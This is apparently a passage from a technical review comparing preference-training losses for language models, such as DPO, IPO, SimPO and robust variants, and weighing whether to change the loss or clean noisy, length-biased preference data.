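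They divide the losses into two types. A pairwise loss (DPO, IPO, SimPO, ORPO) depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. A pointwise loss (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO, ASFT) also pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down separately. The table shows the best result for each loss on two tasks. GPT-4o judged the summaries.

| Loss | Type | TL;DR win rate, Llama 3.2 3B | Arena-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B |
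|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | 35.6% | 2.6% |
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2% | 19.0% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4% | 19.1% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6% | 21.5% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2% | 20.9% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6% | 17.3% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8% | 15.1% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4% | 15.2% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2% | 13.5% |

On summaries, seven of the eight losses scored within 2.4 points of each other. The judge compared only 500 summaries per model, so sampling error alone could explain that range. On Arena-Hard, the pairwise losses all beat the pointwise ones. SimPO scored highest, at 21.5%, but its confidence interval overlaps with DPO's.

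Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 showed the same division between pairwise and pointwise losses at 8B, so longer answers are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The best of many settings can come out on top by luck, so Gorbatovski and colleagues also averaged each loss's three best settings on that benchmark. Every pairwise average was still higher than every pointwise one. Of the 70 ways to split the eight losses into two groups of four, the split by type produced the largest difference on every measure at 8B (p = 1/70 ≈ 0.014).

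The pattern recurred on Mistral 7B, where every pairwise loss beat every pointwise loss on all three measures. On the 3B model, chat results were mixed. No pairwise loss was consistently best. ORPO did best overall on Llama 8B, while IPO had the highest length-controlled win rate on Mistral and SimPO had the highest Arena-Hard score there.

Gorbatovski and colleagues explain the division by the average score that a model gives to all answers to a prompt. Raising or lowering every score by the same amount changes neither the ranking of the answers nor a pairwise loss. Some of these shifts do lower a pointwise loss, even on pairs that the model already ranks correctly, so a model with limited capacity may have less left for the hard pairs. On an easy task the model has capacity to spare, and on a very hard one neither type of loss works well, so the two types should differ most on tasks of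 medium difficulty. Toy experiments and some measurements on real data support this account, but it remains a hypothesis.

Cal-DPO, which is designed to keep chosen answers from becoming less probable, scored almost 4 points below DPO on Arena-Hard here, so preventing that drop in probability may lower performance. In Li's test, the loss labelled CalDPO scored slightly above DPO, though not significantly.

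Tuning made IPO and DPO practically equal on Arena-Hard. DPO had led IPO by almost 5 points on AlpacaEval 2 in Yang and colleagues' comparison, but at least part of that lead may be due to their settings.

### Two smaller comparisons disagree

Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Alignment*, tested DPO, IPO, KTO and contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), which drops the reference model and adds a supervised term. They trained base, fine-tuned and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback. They conclude that KTO consistently outperforms the others across 13 benchmarks, but their results for the instruction-tuned model don't support that.

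| Training | MT-Bench (out of 10) | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.47 | 37.7% | 49.5% |
| DPO | 7.51 | 33.6% | 68.2% |
| IPO | 7.60 | 38.1% | 67.0% |
| KTO | 7.51 | 38.3% | 67.0% |
| CPO | 7.08 | 38.5% | 63.9% |

A different method leads on each of the three benchmarks, and KTO leads on none. DPO has the best score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and the worst on GSM8K. Li notes that this study used neither repeated runs nor a correction for multiple comparisons. Differences of a tenth of a point on MT-Bench could easily be due to chance.

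The variants' ranking also depended on the starting model. When Saeidi and colleagues trained the base model without supervised fine-tuning first, DPO and IPO did poorly on MT-Bench, while KTO and CPO scored about as well as the fine-tuned model. CPO's supervised term may have partly made up for the missing fine-tuning, but KTO has no such term, so this can't be the only reason.

In *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent test on a very different task, in which a model had to write an Amazon review in the style of a particular user. The score, ROUGE-1, measured how many words the model's review shared with the user's real one.

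| Loss | Films and TV | CDs and vinyl |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.355 | 0.371 |
| KTO | 0.352 | 0.364 |
| ORPO | 0.345 | 0.354 |
| CPO | 0.320 | 0.359 |
| IPO | 0.252 | 0.161 |

DPO narrowly beat KTO on this measure, but KTO did slightly better on ROUGE-L, which is based on matching sequences of words. IPO was far behind on every measure, although it had tied DPO in Gorbatovski and colleagues' tuned comparison and beaten it in Li's corrected runs.

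Jin and colleagues call this test preliminary and describe no separate tuning for each loss. Their main experiments used DPO with β = 1. If IPO ran at the same value, its target for h was only 0.5, which is too small a gap to teach the model much. A target near zero should leave the model close to where it started, but the paper gives no score for the starting model on these two tasks, so we can't tell whether the model learned too little from IPO or was damaged by training. The result is a reason to be cautious about using IPO without tuning, but it doesn't settle how well the method works.

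### Why many losses behave alike

Several variants are designed to produce nearly the same result as DPO. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) presents Opal, a procedure that reduces preference losses to a standard form. Opal treats each loss as a series of operations on a margin. These operations can add a term for each answer, multiply the margin by a weight, or apply a function such as the logistic loss. Two losses count as equivalent if their standard forms match.

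Gaikwad analysed 33 methods, 25 of which reduce to 14 forms. Ten methods, including conservative and robust DPO, share DPO's form. SimPO has the same form as ORPO. IPO and R-DPO each differ in form from DPO.

The losses are equivalent here only in that they lead to the same ranking of answers. In the earlier example with 10% of labels flipped, DPO, cDPO and rDPO all favoured the better answer, but by different amounts, and the amount affects how often the model writes that answer.

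Gaikwad accepts that equivalent losses can have gradients of different sizes and end with different parameters, but claims that their gradients always have the same sign. However, the gradients of cDPO and DPO have opposite signs once a pair's margin passes cDPO's target. Opal therefore explains why flip corrections may not change which answer wins, but it can't show how they will perform on noisy labels in practice.

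Theory doesn't identify a best loss either. *DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the Bradley–Terry model with a broader theory of human choice that allows for people declining to choose. It proves that any valid combination of loss and reward formula is compatible with any model of choice in the framework. The framework also covers margins and length corrections. Deriving a loss from assumptions about how people choose is therefore weak evidence that it will train a better model.

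Even when the losses differ, the trained models may have little time to diverge. At the start of training, the gradients of IPO and SLiC, like those of cDPO and rDPO, point in the same direction as DPO's and differ only in size, which matters little with Adam.

If a typical pair has reached z = 0.4, DPO's gradient weight is 80% of its initial value. At ε = 0.1, cDPO's is 75% and rDPO's is 84%. IPO's is already down to 20% because its target is z = 0.5. In a short run, cDPO and rDPO should therefore stay close to DPO, and IPO should separate from it first. Li's configuration implies only about 150 updates per run at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which may be why so many of the 20 losses finished close together.

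Tuning can affect results much more than the choice of loss. ORPO and ASFT originally had no β, which is the same as fixing it at 1. Gorbatovski and colleagues added and tuned β, keeping the learning rate that had worked best without it.

| Loss | Gain on TL;DR, 3B | Gain on AlpacaEval 2, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 7.0 points | 3.5 points |
| ASFT | 43.4 points | 8.3 points |

Tuning β raised ASFT from about 44% to 87% on TL;DR. After tuning, the eight losses differed by at most 5.4 points on that task. A paper that compared tuned DPO with untuned ASFT would have reported a large advantage for DPO.

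The order of the training steps can matter as much. As designed, ORPO combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in a single step. Trained that way on UltraFeedback, Llama 3.1 8B had a length-controlled win rate of 14.8%. When Gorbatovski and colleagues did the supervised fine-tuning first and then used only ORPO's preference term, the win rate rose to 24.1%, slightly above DPO's 23.4%. The amount of fine-tuning data also affected the ranking. ASFT beat ORPO and SimPO with 3% of the usual amount, but the pairwise losses generally did better with more than 5%.

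These results also limit what a comparison at equal settings can prove. Li gave DPO and IPO the same β of 0.1, but near the start of training this gives DPO a target gap four times as large as IPO's. Tuning each loss separately is fairer, but it measures how good each loss can be after dozens of runs, whereas default settings show what a developer gets without that effort.

### Which comparisons test the repairs

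A robust loss should be tested on data with known label errors, and a length correction on data or scores that separate length from quality. Most of the broad comparisons include neither test, and the experiments that include one usually cover only a few losses. The table lists the four comparisons above alongside some of the more targeted experiments from earlier.

| Comparison | Losses | Label errors added | Control for length |
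|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 20 | No | No |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | 8 | No | Length-controlled scores |
| Saeidi and colleagues | 4 | No | No |
| Jin and colleagues | 5 | No | No |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | DPO, IPO, SLiC, cDPO, rDPO | 40% | No |
| Luo and colleagues | Include DPO, cDPO, rDPO | 10–30% | No |
| Lu and colleagues | Include DPO, R-DPO, SimPO, SamPO | No | Length-controlled scores; pairs split by length |
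| Fisch and colleagues | DPO, IPO, distillation | No | Training data with a known length bias |

On label errors, the flip experiments favour rDPO over DPO. Luo and colleagues' result counts for more than that of Chowdhury and colleagues, who were testing their own method, rDPO. Luo and colleagues compared DPO, cDPO and rDPO with a different method that they proposed, so they had no obvious reason to favour one of the three. However, they used the same β for every loss, and DPO with a lower β might recover some of rDPO's advantage.

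The evidence on length correction is less consistent. Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned every loss and scored their chat models with a length-controlled measure, yet SimPO did not consistently lead. They trained on UltraFeedback without varying how strongly its labels favour long answers, so their results help to assess SimPO as a general replacement for DPO but don't show how much it would help on data with a severe length bias. They did not test R-DPO, SamPO or LD-DPO, so the comparisons between those three still come from papers that proposed one of them or a competing method.

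None of the four broad comparisons includes REBEL or any other method that fits h to measured reward differences. Nvidia's experiments compared DPO with a similar squared loss on the same fixed pairs, and DPO did better, but the labels were clean.

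## Is it better to change the loss or to fix the data?

A developer can relabel, filter, balance or regenerate the preference pairs and then train with plain DPO instead of changing the loss. Fixing the data looks like the better first step when the developer can reliably check the labels. But cleaning rarely removes every fault and can add new ones, so changing the loss may still help afterwards.

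### UltraMix filters five datasets

Djuhera and colleagues built a dataset called UltraMix from the five open datasets they had audited: UltraFeedback, HelpSteer, a set of code pairs, and two broader mixtures called TuluDPO and ORPO (the second shares its name with a loss). Llama 3.3 70B rated each prompt's quality and difficulty and identified its task type, and the reward model FsfairX scored both answers. They then selected pairs in four steps:

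1. Keep a pair if its prompt is good or excellent and not very easy, and if the chosen answer scores higher than the rejected one.
2. Within each dataset, drop the quarter of pairs with the lowest-scoring chosen answers. For the code pairs, drop the lowest 80%.
3. Remove duplicate prompts, which leaves 170,000 pairs.
4. Add back 17,000 maths and code pairs and 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs, accepting average prompts for the last group.

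The final version has 190,000 pairs, 81% of them from TuluDPO, and is 30% smaller than TuluDPO. The table shows average scores on 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, maths, code and instruction-following. All training used length-normalised DPO.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| TuluDPO, 273,000 pairs | 54.0 | 59.6 |
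| TuluDPO without pairs that FsfairX contradicts | 54.9 | 60.5 |
| Five datasets, FsfairX check only | 51.7 | 57.8 |
| Five datasets, every filter except the FsfairX check | 52.9 | 58.8 |
| UltraMix, first version (170,000 pairs) | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| UltraMix, final version (190,000 pairs) | 56.0 | 62.0 |

UltraMix also beat TuluDPO on six other models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Across all eight models it led by 1.1–2.5 points, and training time fell roughly in proportion to the number of pairs.

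Djuhera and colleagues conclude that no single filter is enough. That is true of the pooled datasets, but removing contradicted pairs from TuluDPO alone gave 37–47% of UltraMix's improvement over TuluDPO. The same filter improved all five datasets on both models, by 0.5–1.5 points. These gains are the study's clearest evidence that repairing preference labels helps, because the rest of the UltraMix recipe also changes which prompts and tasks the model is trained on.

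The first version of UltraMix scored lower than TuluDPO on code and instruction-following, so strict filtering had evidently removed useful examples. Djuhera and colleagues credit the final improvement to the 3,000 pairs they added last. However, their figures imply that TuluDPO pairs rose by about 12,000 in that step and UltraFeedback pairs fell by about 9,000, so the step must have changed more than those 3,000 pairs.

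They also chose what to add after seeing the benchmark results, which may slightly inflate the final scores. Llama's largest gain was on TruthfulQA, and some of UltraFeedback's prompts come from that benchmark. Without TruthfulQA, Llama's lead over TuluDPO falls from 2.1 to 1.7 points, so the shared questions can't explain most of the improvement.

### Choosing prompts by preference variance

Some prompts may not be worth labelling. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) look for prompts on which the model's answers differ clearly in quality. The model writes several answers to each prompt (five in their analysis), and an external reward model scores them. The Bradley–Terry model converts each difference in score into a preference probability. The variance of these probabilities is the prompt's preference variance, which ranges from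 0, when all answers score the same, to 0.25, when every comparison has a certain winner.

For example, if five answers to a prompt score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the variance of their pairwise preference probabilities under a Bradley-Terry model is 0.13, while scores of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4 give 0.09. Selecting prompts by the gap between the best and worst scores would treat the two prompts as equally useful.

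Guo and colleagues argue that prompts with low variance can produce only small DPO gradients. Their first theorem measures variance with the model's own implicit reward. As stated, it can't hold at the start of training, when every implicit reward is zero, because the variance is then zero but each labelled pair still has a gradient weight of 0.5. The second theorem uses the external reward model and adds several error terms, which can be large enough to allow large gradients on low-variance prompts. The experiments support the method better than the theorems do.

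In the most striking one, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest variance, using the dataset's own pairs.

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 24.2% | 21.3% |
| All prompts | 32.5% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
| Top 10% by variance | 34.3% | 37.0% | 30.3% |

The small subset did at least as well as the full data with a tenth of the training compute. Whether it did better is less clear, because the standard error of a win rate on AlpacaEval 2 is about 1.7 points. The comparison also doesn't include a random 10% of prompts, which might have done nearly as well. When Guo and colleagues compared halves of the data, the high-variance half beat a random half by 0.2–3.4 points on the length-controlled measure.

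The paper describes UltraFeedback's labels as human, although GPT-4 supplied the scores. The method would still suit human labelling, because a developer can select the prompts before paying anyone to compare answers. It reduces near-ties but does not correct wrong labels on the prompts it keeps.

### Estimating how careful each annotator is

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, consider labels from chatbot users, who sometimes see two answers and click on the one they prefer. Many users may click carelessly, and the company can't check every choice. Cai and Li propose generating the two answers with different models, one stronger than the other.

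Suppose people who pay attention prefer the stronger model's answer a share μ of the time. A user with attentiveness η then chooses it with probability

½ + η(μ − ½).

At η = 1 the user judges as carefully as possible, and at η = 0 the user clicks at random. The table shows the expected number of times two users choose the stronger model in 50 comparisons.

| μ | Attentive user, η = 1 | Careless user, η = 0.2 |
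|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 49 | 30 |
| 0.74 | 37 | 27 |
| 0.50 | 25 | 25 |

An expectation-maximisation algorithm alternates between estimating each user's attentiveness, η, and estimating how attentiveness varies across all users. It needs some outside information about μ, because users' choices alone can't distinguish full attention (η = 1) with μ = 0.6 from η = 0.2 with μ = 1. In both cases, the user chooses the stronger model 60% of the time. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ from a few dozen expert labels.

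The test used 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each, and a reward model made the attentive choices. Removing the fifth of users with the lowest estimated attentiveness before DPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's win rate over its starting model by 1–6 points in four tests. When both answers in a comparison came from the same model, filtering left the win rate at 59%, although removing users by their true attentiveness would have raised it to 67%.

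The simulated users behaved exactly as the method assumes, but a real user might consistently prefer the weaker model's style, and the algorithm would treat this minority preference as careless labelling.

The estimates could also help with a corrected loss. A random click gives the wrong label half the time, so a user's flip rate is (1 − η)/2, or 0.4 for the careless user in the table. Robust DPO could set ε to each user's flip rate and keep everyone's labels. Cai and Li describe robust losses as complementary to their approach, but their main experiments use only DPO.

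### Near-ties, length and the model's own answers

There is less evidence for removing near-ties than for removing contradicted labels. On HelpSteer3, a newer human-labelled dataset, Djuhera and colleagues kept only pairs whose reward gap was above the 60th percentile. This lowered Llama's and Qwen's average scores on both groups of benchmarks by 0.2–1.5 points. Keeping every pair whose chosen answer scored higher, however narrowly, raised the same averages by 0.3–0.5 points. The first filter removed far more data, which may explain part of the difference, but close pairs with correct labels seem to be useful.

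Guo and colleagues also found that selecting prompts by large reward gaps worked poorly. On HH and WebGPT, selecting the half of prompts with the largest gaps gave uncorrected win rates 1–2 points lower than selecting the high-variance half, and only 0.1–1.7 points higher than selecting the low-variance half.

Balancing length means selecting pairs so that chosen and rejected answers are equally long on average. At the start of DPO training, every pair has the same gradient weight. With balanced data, making all tokens more probable would then reduce the loss on some pairs by as much as it increased the loss on others, so DPO should have no initial incentive to do it. Balancing may become less effective later in training, when some pairs have more weight than others.

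The choice of method still matters even with balanced data. In Fisch and colleagues' tests, distillation beat DPO and IPO when the longer summary won half of the pairs. But their judge tended to favour longer summaries, so pairs balanced this way may not have reflected its preferences accurately.

Generating new pairs from the model being trained probably helps more than either kind of filtering. In the REBEL experiments, DPO's length-controlled win rate was about 17 points higher with the model's own answers than in earlier work with the original UltraFeedback pairs. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a win rate of 34.9% after training on the best and worst of its own answers to a random half of UltraFeedback's prompts, compared with 32.5% after training on the original pairs for all the prompts. Neither comparison isolates the source of the answers, because a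 reward model's labels also replaced GPT-4's.

If the model can't write a good answer to a prompt, the chosen answer in a fresh pair is just the better of two bad ones. Using answers from a single model also rules out Cai and Li's check on annotators, unless the developer samples from two versions of that model.

Changes to the loss can matter just as much. In *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, SimPO's length-controlled win rate was about 7 points above DPO's on both Llama 3 and Mistral, though giving each pair its own margin raised DPO's by only 1.0 point on Llama 3 and 1.3 points on Mistral. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) concludes that the algorithm matters far less than the starting model and the data, but the SimPO result is a reason not to treat that as a fixed rule.

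### Does a corrected loss still help after cleaning?

The most direct test would be to train models with several losses on both the raw and the cleaned version of a dataset. Djuhera and colleagues, Guo and colleagues, and Cai and Li all varied the data while keeping to one loss, so their main results can't show whether it is better to change the loss or to fix the data.

Experiments that add artificial errors provide indirect evidence on whether to change the loss or fix the data, because the dataset without added label flips resembles one that has been cleaned very well. The table shows each loss's advantage over DPO in percentage points, calculated from Wu and colleagues' results on HH and Liang and colleagues' results on UltraFeedback.

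| Loss | Measure | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | Ranking accuracy, HH | +0.8 | +1.2 | +1.9 |
| Dr. DPO | Ranking accuracy, HH | +2.6 | +2.9 | +3.6 |
| ROPO, loss only | Win rate, UltraFeedback | −1.4 | +1.4 | +3.6 |

All three losses helped less when there were fewer errors, and ROPO became slightly harmful. rDPO and Dr. DPO still helped, perhaps because HH already contains many wrong labels. At the highest noise level, perfect cleaning would have helped more than any of these losses. Undoing the added 40% of flips would have improved DPO by about 8 points in both experiments.

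No real filter can fix every error, and the errors it misses won't be random. They will tend to be on pairs where the checker makes the same mistake as the annotator. rDPO assumes random flips, so after real cleaning a developer may see less benefit from it than the small advantage that remains in these tests.

### What each repair has to assume

Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong, and a reward model is also wrong on 20% of pairs. Flipping every label that differs from the reward model's prediction would make all the labels match its predictions, so 20% would still be wrong. Relabelling helps only if the new labels are more accurate than the original ones on the pairs that change.

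Filtering can help even when the checker is no better than the annotators, because a mislabelled pair stays in the data only if both make the same mistake. The last column below is calculated from the earlier rule that rDPO needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs when a share ε of the labels is wrong.

| Data | Pairs left | Wrong labels | Worth in clean pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 20% | 36 |
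| Filter, independent mistakes | 68 | 6% | 53 |
| Filter, checker repeats half of the annotators' mistakes | 80 | 12.5% | 45 |

Filtering is clearly worthwhile if the checker and the annotators make mistakes independently, but about half of the gain disappears if the checker repeats half of the annotators' mistakes. Some overlap is likely because FsfairX's developers trained it partly on UltraFeedback's labels. The calculation also leaves out any harm from losing difficult or unusual prompts.

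Cleaning can strengthen a bias. In the earlier example, annotators favoured an answer that was 200 tokens longer but 0.3 points worse. If a reward model with the same bias were used to clean the data, it would remove the pairs in which someone had correctly chosen the shorter answer and keep those with the wrong label. The cleaned data would need a length correction more than the raw data did.

A corrected loss needs no checker, but it has a setting that can't be determined from the labels, such as ε in rDPO, α in R-DPO or the margin in offset DPO. Cleaning the data also changes the right value. If a developer filters the data as in the second row and leaves ε at 0.2, rDPO will overcorrect, because only 6% of the remaining labels are wrong. Its loss would then have no finite minimum on pairs where everyone agrees.

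Filtering also has settings to choose. Djuhera and colleagues had to choose several percentile cut-offs and tried only a few. Cai and Li found that the best share of users to remove depended on how many were careless, which a developer doesn't know in advance. But a developer can inspect the pairs that a filter removes and ask people to check a sample of them. A wrong ε produces no such list, so the developer has to look for its effects in the trained model.
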